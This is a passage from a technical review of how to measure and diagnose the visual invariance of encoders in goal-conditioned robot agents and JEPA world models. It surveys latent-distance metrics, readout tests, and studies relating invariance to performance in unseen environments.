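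On three of the tasks, SMWM did about as well as CF-JEPA, so the inverse loss probably accounts for most of the improvement there. The split helped on Reacher, where the thin arm fills little of the image, and when there were many more distractors. With 64 distractor rectangles in Push-T, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and SMWM 27%. With 32 in Two-Room, the rates were 82% and 46%.

The OGBench-Cube scores are a poor measure of how well an agent perceives the current scene. Actions in this task directly command the position of the robot's hand, so the agent needs only the goal latent, and success did not change when Byrd and colleagues covered the whole scene. They therefore added a reaching task in which the agent controls the arm's joints and has to see how the arm is bent. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA came within 2 centimetres of the goal in 35% of trials, compared with 22% for SMWM and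 21% for LeWorldModel. This lead is uncertain because CF-JEPA's results had a standard deviation of 12 points across the three training runs.

All three models were trained and tested with the same family of distractors, so the results measure learning amid distraction, not performance in unseen environments.

The inverse loss seems to reduce performance in clean scenes. CF-JEPA and SMWM trail LeWorldModel by 20 points or more on Reacher. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, where a model that used an inverse loss alone scored 63% on Reacher. When they also trained the latents to predict the measured physical state, the score rose to 85% on Reacher and from 83% to 98% on Push-T. This requires state measurements during training, but not when the agent acts. They did not test changes in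 appearance.

### Collapse when little of the image moves

LeWorldModel can lose the relevant state even without moving distractors. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built SLIM, a set of scenes where a small disc must reach a coloured zone or push one of several small objects into it. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's state completely solved all but the hardest level, so the scenes did not cause LeWorldModel's failures.

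Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. An encoder that leaves out the disc and the objects therefore adds little to the prediction loss. Strohm and colleagues trained a network to read the disc's position from LeWorldModel's latents, and its error averaged 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing the average position. The predicted latents barely depended on the actions, so all candidate plans had nearly the same cost and the search had little basis for choosing between them. SIGReg did not prevent this, even at three times its usual weight, because it does not determine which differences between images the latents preserve.

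Adding an inverse loss reduced the reading error to 8.5 pixels and raised overall success to 35%. Most of this success came from scenes in which the disc only had to reach a zone, where the planner succeeded 99% of the time. Success was 24% and 16% on the first two levels of pushing and zero on the hardest. The 16% is the best evidence of purposeful pushing, because moving in one well-chosen direction regardless of the goal solved 20% of the first level but none of the second. Part of the remaining problem was how far ahead the planner could plan. When Strohm and colleagues also gave it images of intermediate stages, success on these two levels rose to 62% and 55%.

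Their control experiments trace this particular fault to the encoder. Success was 30% when the inverse loss trained only the encoder and 1% when it trained only the predictor. Shuffling the actions, which made the loss uninformative, left success near zero. A frozen pre-trained encoder did not solve the problem either, reaching 5% success without the inverse loss and 16% with it.

Strohm and colleagues also varied how much of the image responded to actions. Doubling the radius of the objects made almost no difference, because the disc still rarely moved them. With lighter objects and a larger, faster disc, the changing share of the image rose to 1.10% in one version and 1.65% in another, and the unmodified LeWorldModel succeeded in 10% and 53% of trials, respectively. But this share cannot be the only cause of the collapse, since it is lower in Push-T, which LeWorldModel solves almost perfectly.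 Another possible cause is that SLIM's scenes differ in the number, colour and position of their objects and zones, which gives the encoder other differences to encode in its latents. If so, training such a model on many different tables could make the collapse more likely, unless another loss ties the latents to the agent's actions.

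## Measuring invariance and locating a failure

When a planner fails under background noise, the cause may be its encoder or its predictor. The comparison of Flow-JEPA with LeWorldModel could not determine which, because nobody had measured how far the noise moved the latents. Measuring this requires matched observations, as training PA-SF did. Because the agent is frozen during the measurement and does not learn from the images, the experimenter can also use the test tables.

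### Obtaining matched observations for a measurement

In a simulator, the most exact method is to save a state and render it again with a different table. The shadows are then correct, and the puck is in the same position in both images.

Replaying a sequence of actions also works, but any randomness in the dynamics then looks like a lack of invariance. Han and colleagues found relatively large differences between matched latents on their Pickup task and suggest random dynamics as a possible reason. Randomness could have caused mismatches in the image pairs used for training or in those used for measurement, but only mismatched training pairs would make the encoder worse.

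An experimenter can also edit recorded images. Lyu and colleagues took trajectories from the clean environment, changed only the colours or the background, and averaged the results over 100 episodes and five seeds. This method suits recordings of a real robot if software can cut out the robot and the puck cleanly. But a pasted background lacks the right shadows, and the encoder may react to a visible edge around the puck.

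The choice of states also matters, because trajectories from a familiar table mostly cover the states an agent reaches when it succeeds. On a dark table, an agent that misreads the puck's position soon reaches other states, where its encoder may do worse. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection to comparing separate training runs of one algorithm on a fixed set of states, since this does not directly measure how much behaviour varies in deployment. One can record states on both the familiar and the new table, render each set on both tables, and report the results for each set separately.

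### Distances between latents

Han and colleagues define the latent error rate as

Err(Φ) = average over e and s of ‖Φ(xᵉ(s)) − Φ(x⁰(s))‖ / ‖Φ(xᵉ(s))‖

where x⁰(s) is the image of state s in a fixed reference environment. Perfect invariance gives zero. Multiplying every latent by 100 leaves the rate unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow together. If the average includes the reference environment itself, that environment contributes a zero, which lowers the rate by a third when there are three tables.

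Lyu and colleagues measure the raw latent shift, which has no denominator:

average over s of ‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖

where φ is their encoder and f adds the distractor. This is a good way to find out whether a new background disturbs a given encoder more than a new colour does. It is a poor way to compare two encoders, because each has its own scale. In some tests on a task where a simulated walker has to stand, the latents of DrQ, an agent trained with simple image augmentation, shifted less than those of PIE-G, which uses a pre-trained image encoder. DrQ's actions nevertheless changed more.

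The latent error rate avoids the problem of scale but depends on how far the latents lie from zero. In an invented example, suppose the latent for a puck at position A is (1, 0) on the pale table and (1, 0.2) on the dark one. The two latents are 0.2 apart and the second has a length of 1.02, so the error rate is about 0.20. Adding (10, 0) to every latent changes these two to (11, 0) and (11, 0.2), which are still 0.2 apart, but the error rate falls to about 0.02. The encoder is no better, since the distances between states have not changed and the policy's next layer could subtract the 10.

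Dividing by the distance between states instead of the length of the latent solves this:

ratio = (average distance between latents of the same state on different tables) / (average distance between latents of different states on the same table)

Han and colleagues do not report this ratio, but their theory supports using it, because their bound depends on misalignment divided by separation. Adding a second position, B, to the example gives the following values.

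| Change to the encoder | A on pale and dark | B on pale and dark | Raw shift | Error rate for A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (1, 0.2) | (3, 0), (3, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Divide all latents by 100 | (0.01, 0), (0.01, 0.002) | (0.03, 0), (0.03, 0.002) | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Add (10, 0) to all latents | (11, 0), (11, 0.2) | (13, 0), (13, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Add (10, 0), then move B close to A | (11, 0), (11, 0.2) | (11.02, 0), (11.02, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

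The encoder in the last row has nearly collapsed, and you can see this only from the ratio. If it collapsed completely, both distances would be zero and the ratio would be undefined, which is also easy to notice.

The published error rates for PA-SF are probably less distorted than this example might suggest, because its training includes a penalty that pulls the latents towards zero. When latents average zero, the mean squared distance between two randomly chosen ones is twice their mean squared length, so dividing by length is similar to dividing by the distance between states. Without such a penalty, the latents could be centred far from zero, and the two may not be similar.

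*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes cycle-consistency, which uses nearest neighbours instead of distances. The search starts from the latent of the image at step i of one trajectory, finds the closest latent in a second trajectory, then finds the latent in the first trajectory closest to that one. The image is cycle-consistent if the search ends within one step of i. Adding a constant to all latents or rescaling them doesn't change the result, and the two trajectories need not match.

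However, the reversed encoder from the earlier comparison passes this test. Its latents for puck positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3 on the pale table, and 3, 2 and 1 on the dark one. Starting from position 1 on the pale table, the search goes to position 3 on the dark table and then back to position 1. An experimenter with matched observations can instead count how often the closest latent on the other table belongs to the same state. For the reversed encoder, this happens for only one position in three.

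### Changes in the policy's output

Measuring actions avoids the question of scale, because a centimetre of hand movement means the same for every agent. For a policy that outputs a single action, the goal-conditioned version of Lyu and colleagues' measure is

average over s and g of ‖π(xᵉ(s), g) − π(x⁰(s), g)‖

The goal g stays the same within each pair, so the difference reflects only the changed scene. Changing the goal photograph while keeping the scene fixed gives a separate measure for the goal.

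If the policy outputs probabilities, the experimenter can use the total variation distance introduced earlier or, like Sun and colleagues, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. For a robot arm, the divergence can make an almost deterministic agent appear very sensitive to the background even though its movements hardly change. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 and their means differ by 0.01, the divergence is 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.001 and the same difference in means, it is 50.

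An average also hides how the shifts are spread across actions. A shift of 0.05 in every action gives the same average as a shift of 1 in one action out of twenty, but the single large shift is more likely to knock the puck off the table. Some large shifts are harmless, as in the example of two equally short routes, and a constant encoder gives a shift of zero even though it ignores its input. A large shift also doesn't show whether the encoder moved the latent a long way or the policy responded too strongly to a small movement.

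### Reading the true state from the latent

A more direct test is to train a small network h, called a readout here, to predict the true state from the latents of the training environments. The experimenter then freezes it and measures its error in a new environment e:

average over s of ‖h(Φ(xᵉ(s))) − s‖

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) similarly used a simple proxy task to assess 240 pre-trained representations for a simulated robot.

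Applying these measures to the five encoders for the three-position puck task shows how they differ. Here, the pale table is the reference environment, and the readout trains only on it.

| Encoder | Latent error rate | Ratio | Readout error, pale | Readout error, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | undefined | undefined | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
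| Position and surface | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 if the readout ignores the surface |
| Reversed | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |

The merged encoder has a perfect ratio even though it cannot distinguish positions 1 and 2, because the other pairs of positions keep the average distance high. The same can happen in a real latent that represents the arm well and the puck badly, so the separation should be measured on pairs of states that differ only in the puck's position, by about the success radius. In the readout, only the absolute error reveals the merging. That error is equally bad on both tables, so reporting just the increase from the familiar table to the new one would miss the problem.

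The encoder that represents both position and surface gives the opposite result. Its ratio is poor, but the position readout can still be perfect. A low readout error shows that the position is available but doesn't show that the agent uses it.

Retraining the readout on the new table shows whether the latent still contains the puck's position. For the reversed encoder, the original readout has an error of 1.33 on the dark table, but a readout trained there has an error of zero, so the position is still in the latent in a different form. The retrained readout needs labelled states from the new table, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

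The size of the readout also affects the result. A very large network might extract a position that the policy could never use, and a linear one might miss a position that the policy can easily extract. A readout about the same size as the policy network is a reasonable compromise. On a real robot, someone has to measure the true positions, for example with markers on the puck.

PA-SF can also be checked without measured positions. Han and colleagues encoded an image from one training table and decoded it with another table's number. In the reconstruction, the surface changed, but the arm and objects stayed almost exactly where they were. One could test an unseen table by encoding its image and decoding it with a training table's number. If the puck appears in the wrong place, the encoder probably encoded the image incorrectly, although the error may also come from the decoder.

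### Which network to measure

The measured invariance can depend on which of the agent's networks the experimenter tests. Garcin and colleagues studied agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. The actor and critic can share an encoder or have separate encoders. The agents had no goal inputs and trained on 200 levels of each of 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark.

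Garcin and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the latent and the identity of the training level, instead of matching observations. Mutual information here measures how much knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the level. When they used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with separate encoders for the actor and critic, the actor's latent contained 20% less information about the level than the shared latent had, and the critic's contained 35% more. Someone who measured only the critic would conclude that separation had made the agent less invariant, even though the actor, which chooses the agent's actions, had become more invariant.

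In the assembly-line example, whether to accept a part depends only on the part, but the value of the current state also depends on how many parts are left, which varies by level. Encoding the level can therefore help the critic estimate value. For the puck, values should not depend on the table if the starts, goals and dynamics are the same, so a critic that encodes the table would more likely be the source of the failure.

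The reduction in the actor did not occur with every algorithm. Garcin and colleagues also calculated what share of the observations' level information the actor's latent kept. Separation lowered this share from 65% to 52% with PPO. The share rose from 70% to 76% with PPG, which also trains the actor's encoder to predict values, and hardly changed with the related algorithm DCPG.

These shares matter because agents that behave differently also collect different images. The separate PPO actor's latent contained 37% more information about value than the shared latent. But it kept about the same share of the available value information, 90% compared with 89%. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic had influenced which states the agent visited, and that the images of those states contained more information about value. To compare two encoders fairly, the experimenter should give both the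 same images.

Mutual information is useful when nobody can produce matched observations. But it can be positive for an invariant encoder, as in the assembly line example, and it is zero for a constant one. An agent can also improve without reducing it. Data augmentation raised training and test scores for all three algorithms but changed the measured mutual information very little.

The right latent to measure in a goal-conditioned agent is the one its decisions depend on. In a planner, this is the latent used to compute the distance to the goal. If the distance uses only part of the latent, as in CF-JEPA, a shift in the rest does no direct harm. PA-SF uses one encoder for the scene and the goal, but some agents have a separate goal encoder, which needs its own measurement.

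### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of trials when the scene and the goal photograph show two different training tables, but in only 25% when both show a new dark table. In a simulator, the experimenter can look for the cause as follows, keeping the starts and goals the same throughout.

1. Change only the background of the observation. Put the scene on the dark table and keep the goal photograph on a training table.
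2. Change only the background of the goal. Return the scene to a training table and use a goal photograph from the dark one.
3. Put both on the dark table again, but give the agent familiar latents. At every step, render the current state on a training table, encode that image, and pass its latent to the policy. Replace the goal's latent in the same way. For a planner, replace the latent from which the world model starts predicting.
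4. Apply the readout trained on familiar latents to latents from the dark table. If it fails, train a new readout on the dark table and test it on states that it has not seen.

Step 3 checks the assumption, shared by all the other steps, that the tables differ only in appearance. With familiar latents for both images, the agent's inputs are the same as on the training table, so if the assumption holds, success must return to about 90%. If it doesn't, the dark table differs in some other way, such as its friction, and no improvement to the encoder will fix that. An agent with a memory needs the familiar latents from the start of the episode, because one distorted latent could affect everything that follows.

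| Result | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Only a new scene causes failure | The agent misreads the current scene | Test separate readouts for the arm and the puck |
| Only a new goal photograph causes failure | The agent misreads the goal | Photograph goals on a familiar table, or vary their backgrounds in training |
| Each change alone causes failure, but both together do not | The errors in the two latents cancel | Photograph goals on the table in use |
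| Familiar latents do not restore success | The tables differ in more than appearance | Replay identical actions on both tables and compare the puck's path |
| Familiar latents restore success, and the original readout works on the new table | The state is still readable, but the policy or world model reacts to other changes in the latent | Train the policy or world model on more varied latents |
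| Familiar latents restore success, and only the retrained readout works | The latent contains the state in a different form | Train the encoder on matched images from more tables |
| Familiar latents restore success, but neither readout works | The encoder has lost the state, or the image does not show it | Train a network on the raw images to find the puck |

A planner needs two further tests, because a readable state does not guarantee a good plan. First, the experimenter can run the world model with the same actions from the familiar latent and from the new one, and record the distance between the predictions after each step. If they start 0.1 apart and end 0.8 apart, the world model is amplifying an error that the encoder introduced. If they end 0.02 apart, the prediction is probably not the problem. Second, the experimenter can rank a set of states on the dark table by latent distance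 to the goal and compare that ranking with one by true distance. If the rankings disagree although the readout works, the latent distance gives the puck too little weight. Repeating the comparison on a familiar table shows whether the new background caused the disagreement or the latent distance was already poor.

In the example, suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of trials when only the scene is new, in 88% when only the goal photograph is new, and in 90% with familiar latents. Suppose also that the original readout has an average error of 1 centimetre on the training tables and 9 on the dark one, but a retrained readout has an error of only 1.5. The goal photograph would then be a minor issue, and friction would not be the cause. The encoder still represents the puck's position in the current scene, but in a form that the policy did not learn to use. Retraining the policy on the dark table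 might fix the failure there, but the next unfamiliar table could change the latents in another way.

The agent may also have more than one fault. If its encoder fails to represent the puck on the dark table, the experimenter can't tell from that table whether the policy would have handled a slightly shifted latent. The experimenter should therefore rerun the whole procedure after each repair, preferably on a table they didn't use to guide it.

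## Whether measured invariance predicts performance in unseen environments

An experimenter can measure an encoder's invariance from pairs of images, without running the policy. If that measurement reliably predicted performance, a developer could compare encoders before training any policies, or reject an agent before running it on a real robot. Most of the evidence comes from four studies, only one of which uses goal images. The others cover agents with no goal input, agents given goals as coordinates, and policies that learn by imitation.

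### Removing parts of a single method

The most direct evidence comes from five agents that Han and colleagues trained on Door, the task of pulling a door to a target angle:

- PA-SF in full
- PA-SF without the difference loss, which pushes the latents of different observations apart
- PA-SF without the difference loss or the matching loss, which is Skew-Fit with a decoder that receives the environment's number
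- PA-SF with the matching loss applied to images that do not match
- plain Skew-Fit

Each agent was trained with seven seeds. Its latent error rate (the distance between matched latent vectors relative to their length) was then compared with its error in the door's angle.

In unseen environments, the methods ranked the same by latent error rate as by angle error. Full PA-SF had the lowest error on both, followed by the version without the difference loss and then the version without either loss. Skew-Fit and the version with unmatched images came last.

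The agent with unmatched images adds little to this result because it also failed in training. Its matching loss pulled together latents of different states, so it had trouble telling how far open the door was even in familiar environments. The other four performed almost equally well in training, so differences in how well they learned the task can't explain their different test errors. But with only four agents, the two rankings would agree exactly one time in 24 even if the measures were unrelated.

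Han and colleagues report similar results on Reach and Push. On Pickup, the version without the difference loss did slightly better in unseen environments than full PA-SF. The tasks do not confirm the result independently, because the same losses changed in each. Han and colleagues plot averages over the seven seeds. Pairing each run's latent error rate with its test error would have given 28 comparisons among the four working agents on Door alone.

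The latent error rate might not rank different methods as well as it ranks these versions of one method. Han and colleagues also tested Skew-Fit with augmented images and the two bisimulation agents, MISA and DBC, but the published comparison of latent error rates does not include them. On Door, these three agents had average errors of 0.162, 0.255 and 0.320, respectively, compared with 0.194 for plain Skew-Fit and 0.106 for PA-SF.

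Measuring the latent error rate only in training would have been much less informative. On Door, it was almost zero both for full PA-SF and for the version without the difference loss, so it could not have predicted which would do better in unseen environments. It did separate these two agents from Skew-Fit and the version without either loss, but choosing two of the four agents at random would also pick out the better pair one time in six.

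Full PA-SF also lost some performance in unseen environments on every task:

| Task | Error in training environments | Error in unseen environments | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.067 | 0.076 | 13% |
| Door | 0.058 | 0.106 | 83% |
| Push | 0.060 | 0.069 | 15% |
| Pickup | 0.020 | 0.028 | 40% |

Door has the largest increase even though its latents were almost perfectly invariant in training. Its training error is uncertain because the printed standard deviation, 0.074, is larger than the error itself, though this may be a misprint. The increases are also hard to compare across tasks because only the table's texture changed in Push, while Reach and Door also had new backgrounds, some of them videos.

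### Comparing different algorithms

Lyu and colleagues compared six algorithms for agents without goal inputs. DrQ uses simple image augmentation, and PIE-G uses a pre-trained encoder. CURL adds a contrastive loss, and PAD keeps adapting its encoder after deployment. SODA trains its encoder to produce similar latents for altered copies of an image, and SVEA combines strong augmentation with a modified way of learning values.

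They trained all six for 500,000 steps on clean versions of three simulated tasks: making a two-legged body walk, spinning an object with a finger, and swinging up a pole on a cart. They then measured how far the latents and actions moved when they changed the colours in recorded trajectories or added simple or harder background videos.

The results broadly match earlier reports of these algorithms' test performance. DrQ generally had the largest shifts in both latents and actions, and it often fails in new environments. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalize well, had small shifts on most tasks. CURL and PAD usually fell in between, although their shifts exceeded DrQ's in a few cases.

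So the measurements separate the three weaker methods from the three stronger ones, but they provide much less evidence about the order within each group. Lyu and colleagues present the shifts as bar charts and take most of the test returns from other papers, so they calculate no correlation between the two. PAD's result is also hard to interpret, because a measurement made before PAD adapts may not describe the encoder it ends up using.

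The pattern was less consistent on a fourth task, in which the simulated body only has to stand. Lyu and colleagues compared only DrQ, SVEA and PIE-G on this task. As mentioned earlier, DrQ's latents shifted less but its actions changed more, both with changed colours and with the harder videos. This mismatch led Lyu and colleagues to prefer action shift as a measure.

Lyu and colleagues attributed the mismatch to DrQ's policy reacting more strongly to changes in its latent, and they had some independent support for this. On the walking task with distractors, they compared pairs of images and divided the squared difference in actions by the squared difference in latents. The largest ratio was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. Taking square roots, a one-unit shift in the latent could change DrQ's action by up to 4.9 units and PIE-G's by up to 2.8. But they turned to action shift after latent shift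 had given the wrong order, so the standing task can't also count as a fresh test of action shift.

One result on the standing task is more persuasive, because the measurements matched performance even where it departed from the algorithms' general reputations. With the simpler videos, DrQ had smaller shifts than SVEA in both latents and actions, the reverse of the usual order, and it also had the higher test return, 873 compared with 795.

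*Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, shows how much the choice of tests matters. It presents results only for DrQ, SVEA and PIE-G on the walking and spinning tasks with the simpler videos, and all of these results agree with the theory.

Even a perfect ranking would leave the cause unclear, because the algorithms differ in several ways at once. Lyu and colleagues argue that PIE-G is an exception, since it takes the DrQ-v2 algorithm and replaces only the encoder. Measuring PIE-G against DrQ-v2 would be a good controlled comparison, but they used the original DrQ instead.

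### 240 encoders for one robot finger

Träuble and colleagues worked with far more encoders, all of closely related types. Their robot is a three-jointed finger that moves over a bowl-shaped stage containing a cube. In one task the finger must reach the cube, and in the other it must push the cube to a position that changes each episode. The pushing policy receives this position as coordinates, so it is goal-conditioned but does not use goal images.

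They trained 240 variational autoencoders on images of the stage, with different settings and random seeds. Each encoder compresses an image into ten numbers. They froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train policies on top of them. They trained 20 reaching policies on each of the 240 encoders and 10 pushing policies on each of 96 encoders, for a total of 5,760 policies. They then repeated the policy training with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer, which brought the total to 11,520.

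The encoders trained on images with eight cube colours, but the policies trained with only four of them, which created two kinds of shift. In the first, the cube had a colour that only the encoder had seen. In the second, the colour was new to both the encoder and the policy. Tests of the second kind also included some with a sphere instead of a cube and some on a real robot.

The two kinds of shift gave very different answers about what predicts performance:

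| Measurement | Colour new to the policy only | Colour new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Predictive | Not predictive |
| Quality of the encoder's reconstructions | Predictive | Not predictive |
| Accuracy of a state predictor on familiar images | Predictive | Not reliably predictive |
| Disentanglement | Weakly predictive for reaching, but not after adjustment | Not predictive |
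| Accuracy of a state predictor under the same shift | Predictive | Strongly predictive |

Disentanglement means that each number in the latent follows a single factor, such as the cube's colour or its position along one axis. Policies with disentangled encoders were slightly better at reaching cubes whose colour the encoder had seen in training but the policy had not. But these encoders' latents also tended to predict the state more accurately. To separate the two effects, Träuble and colleagues estimated each encoder's expected success from the five encoders with the most similar state-prediction accuracy, and subtracted that estimate. The remaining differences in success no longer correlated with disentanglement.

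The state predictor is a small network like the readout described earlier. Träuble and colleagues trained it to predict the joint angles and the cube's position, rotation and colour from latents of images with some colours. They then tested it on images with other colours, without scoring its colour predictions. Encoders that supported accurate predictions on the new colours also tended to support successful policies on them.

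The link was strong when the colours were new to the encoder. Träuble and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For reaching, the correlation was about 0.8 in one of the two sets of fully trained policies and 0.9 in the other. The same predictor's accuracy on familiar colours had a correlation of between −0.2 and −0.1 with performance on these new colours. With 240 encoders, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.75 to 0.84, counting only sampling error, so this evidence is much firmer than a ranking of four agents.

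### Usable information is not the same as invariance

These results do not show that the most invariant encoder is best. An autoencoder has to reproduce the cube's colour, so its latent should change when the colour does. The state predictor can still succeed by ignoring that part of the latent, just as a policy can use the puck's position and ignore the number that represents the table's surface.

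The predictor's accuracy is also low when the representation collapses, because a constant latent contains no information about the cube's position. The score therefore depends on both whether the latent contains the state and whether it represents the state the same way after the shift. Most of the correlation came from predictions of the cube's position and rotation, which makes sense because the policy receives the joint angles directly and needs the encoder mainly to locate the cube.

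Whether accuracy predicts performance also depends on the type of model used to measure it. Träuble and colleagues tested a small neural network with the policy's architecture and a method based on decision trees. On familiar images, the neural network's accuracy predicted how well policies would handle colours new only to the policies, but the decision trees' accuracy did not.

The penalty on the policy's weights also shows that the encoder is only part of the explanation, because adding it generally improved performance under both kinds of shift with the same encoders. No measurement of the encoder alone could have detected this improvement. However, the penalty reduced reward in training, slightly for reaching and substantially for pushing.

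Policies can also perform well on unfamiliar images. Träuble and colleagues tested 960 policies on a reaching task after replacing the cube with a sphere, a shape absent from the encoders' training data. When the sphere had familiar colours, all the policies came within 5 centimetres of it on average. When the colours were also new, almost 70% still did. The object's exact shape matters little for reaching, so the encoder only had to locate it.

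This study resembles the puck task more than Lyu and colleagues' experiments do, but its shifts mostly changed the object. A new tabletop changes a much larger part of the image and may contain shapes that look like the puck. The study also did not test whether a new background distorts the latent of a goal image.

### A more invariant policy that did worse

An encoder can also become less sensitive to distractors by losing information that the task requires. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in robot policies trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning or goal images. In both tasks, a robot arm picks up an object and places it in a container. The container is always in the same place in the first task, but its position varies in the second.

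Three policies were trained on 100 clean demonstrations per task. The first used a standard imitation method. The second also trained on images with distracting objects pasted in. The third added a loss that directs attention to the relevant object, and an image crop showing what that object looks like. The test scenes contained other objects and containers that resembled the correct ones in colour, shape, or neither.

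For the second task, Chavan and colleagues compared the policies' internal representations in matched scenes with and without distractors. They measured the shift during placement as a cosine distance, which is zero when two representations point in the same direction. They also scored, from −1 to 1, how clearly the representations separated scenes with the container on the left from those with it on the right.

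| Measurement in the second task | Standard | Pasted distractors | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by distractors | 0.1993 | 0.0011 | 0.0125 |
| Separation of left and right containers | 0.0095 | 0.0889 | 0.2037 |
| Correct placement after picking up and lifting | 33.3% | 66.3% | 100.0% |
| Success in the whole task | 14.0% | 64.0% | 88.5% |

The policy trained with pasted distractors was the most invariant of the three. Its representation shifted about a tenth as much as that of the policy with all the changes, but it placed the object correctly much less often. Across the three policies, the rate of correct placement was more closely related to the separation of container positions than to invariance.

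On the first task, however, the policy with pasted distractors did better, succeeding in 100% of trials compared with 94.5% for the policy with all the changes. The container never moves in this task, so a policy does not need to locate it, and losing its position would do little harm.

Each simulated success rate comes from 600 trials but only three training runs per policy. The ranking by container separation also covers just three policies, and a random ranking of three would agree with it one time in six. The third policy also had extra information, because the image crop identified the correct object and container. Chavan and colleagues describe their analysis of the representations as correlational.

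They also tested the standard policy and the policy with all the changes on a real arm, with 20 trials per task and condition. With distractors, the standard policy never succeeded, while the changed policy succeeded 13 times in the first task and 12 in the second, a clear difference even with so few trials. However, they did not test the most invariant policy on the real arm, so the evidence that greater invariance can accompany worse placement comes only from simulation.

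Their results by stage show that an average shift over the whole episode could also miss the stage at which the policy fails. In the second task, three distracting objects of the same colour as the target cut the rate of correct picking to 39.2%. Once the arm had picked up the right object, it lifted it in 93.8% of cases and then placed it correctly in 95.5%. With two containers of the same shape as the correct one, picking stayed at 97.5%, but correct placement after lifting fell to 33.9%.

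### Whether lower invariance causes the failures

Han and colleagues come closest to showing cause and effect, because they changed specific losses. Removing the matching loss made the latents less invariant and the test errors larger. But the latent also determines the reward and the practice goals in PA-SF, so the loss could have helped in ways other than increasing invariance. The similar training scores make it less likely that these other effects fully explain the result.

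The matching loss also affects how the policy is trained. If the latents never vary with the table during training, the policy doesn't learn to ignore such variation. A small shift on a new table might then harm it more than the same shift would harm a policy trained on less invariant latents. This effect would hurt PA-SF, so it can't explain PA-SF's advantage. But it means that equal latent shifts need not cause equal losses in performance. The network that receives the latent can reduce the error or amplify it, as with Flow-JEPA and LeWorldModel.

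Comparisons between algorithms can suggest a relationship that does not hold within any of them. Suppose three runs of an algorithm with augmentation have latent shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and succeed in 80%, 82% and 84% of trials. Three runs of an algorithm without augmentation have shifts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and succeed in 40%, 42% and 44%. The correlation between shift and success is −0.92 across all six runs, but within each algorithm the runs with larger shifts do slightly better. Augmentation could have reduced the shift but improved the policy through a different mechanism.

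This problem affects Träuble and colleagues' results less, because their encoders were all autoencoders and they trained all their policies with the same algorithm. They also tested one likely cause of better generalization directly, by adding noise to the images while training the encoders. This improved performance when the cube's colours were new to the encoder, as well as transfer to the real robot. The result shows that changing the encoder's training can improve generalization, but not that greater invariance caused the improvement.

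*A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (2019) reports experiments that varied invariance more directly, using image classifiers with different levels of invariance to factors unrelated to the task. Classifiers whose predictions changed less often when these factors varied had lower test errors. But the type of network also mattered. When irrelevant factors changed more than 20% of predictions, ResNet and DenseNet generalized better than the older VGG. An agent's error, unlike a classifier's, can also affect everything it sees afterwards.

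In a simulator, a more direct test for a goal-conditioned agent extends the earlier check in which an agent on a new table received familiar latents. At each step, the experimenter gives the policy a mixture of the familiar latent and the new one:

z_α = z_familiar + α · (z_new − z_familiar)

The policy receives the familiar latent when α = 0, the new one when α = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. The policy, the physical task and the goal stay the same, so if success falls from 90% to 25% as α rises from 0 to 1, the shift in the latent caused the drop. Intermediate values show how much of the shift the policy can tolerate, although some mixtures may be unlike the latent of any real image.

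The experimenter should also try shifts of the same size in random directions. If success stays at 88%, the size of the shift doesn't explain the failure well, and its direction matters more. For example, the new table may move the latent in the direction that normally represents a puck farther to the left. An average distance between latents can't distinguish that shift from a harmless one of equal length.

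### What can be known before the test

Most of the successful predictions above used information from the test environment. Han and colleagues measured their most informative latent error rates in the unseen environments themselves, and Lyu and colleagues added the test distractors to recorded images. Such measurements help explain a failure, or choose between agents once images of the new environment are available, but they do not show that a developer could have predicted the result from the training environments alone.

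Measurements from familiar data have predicted performance less reliably. The latent error rate in training did not distinguish between the two best agents on Door. In Träuble and colleagues' study, training reward, reconstruction quality and ordinary state-prediction accuracy no longer predicted performance in simulation once the colours were new to the encoder. Reconstruction quality did correlate weakly with performance on the real robot.

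Knowing that an encoder was trained on varied images is also not enough to predict how well an agent will perform in unseen environments. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared agents that learn a world model on top of different encoders. In unfamiliar conditions, pre-trained encoders mostly did no better than encoders trained from scratch, even though some had learned from large and diverse image collections. Only one, VC-1, performed well in both domains tested. The comparison did not measure invariance, so it can't show why the others did worse.

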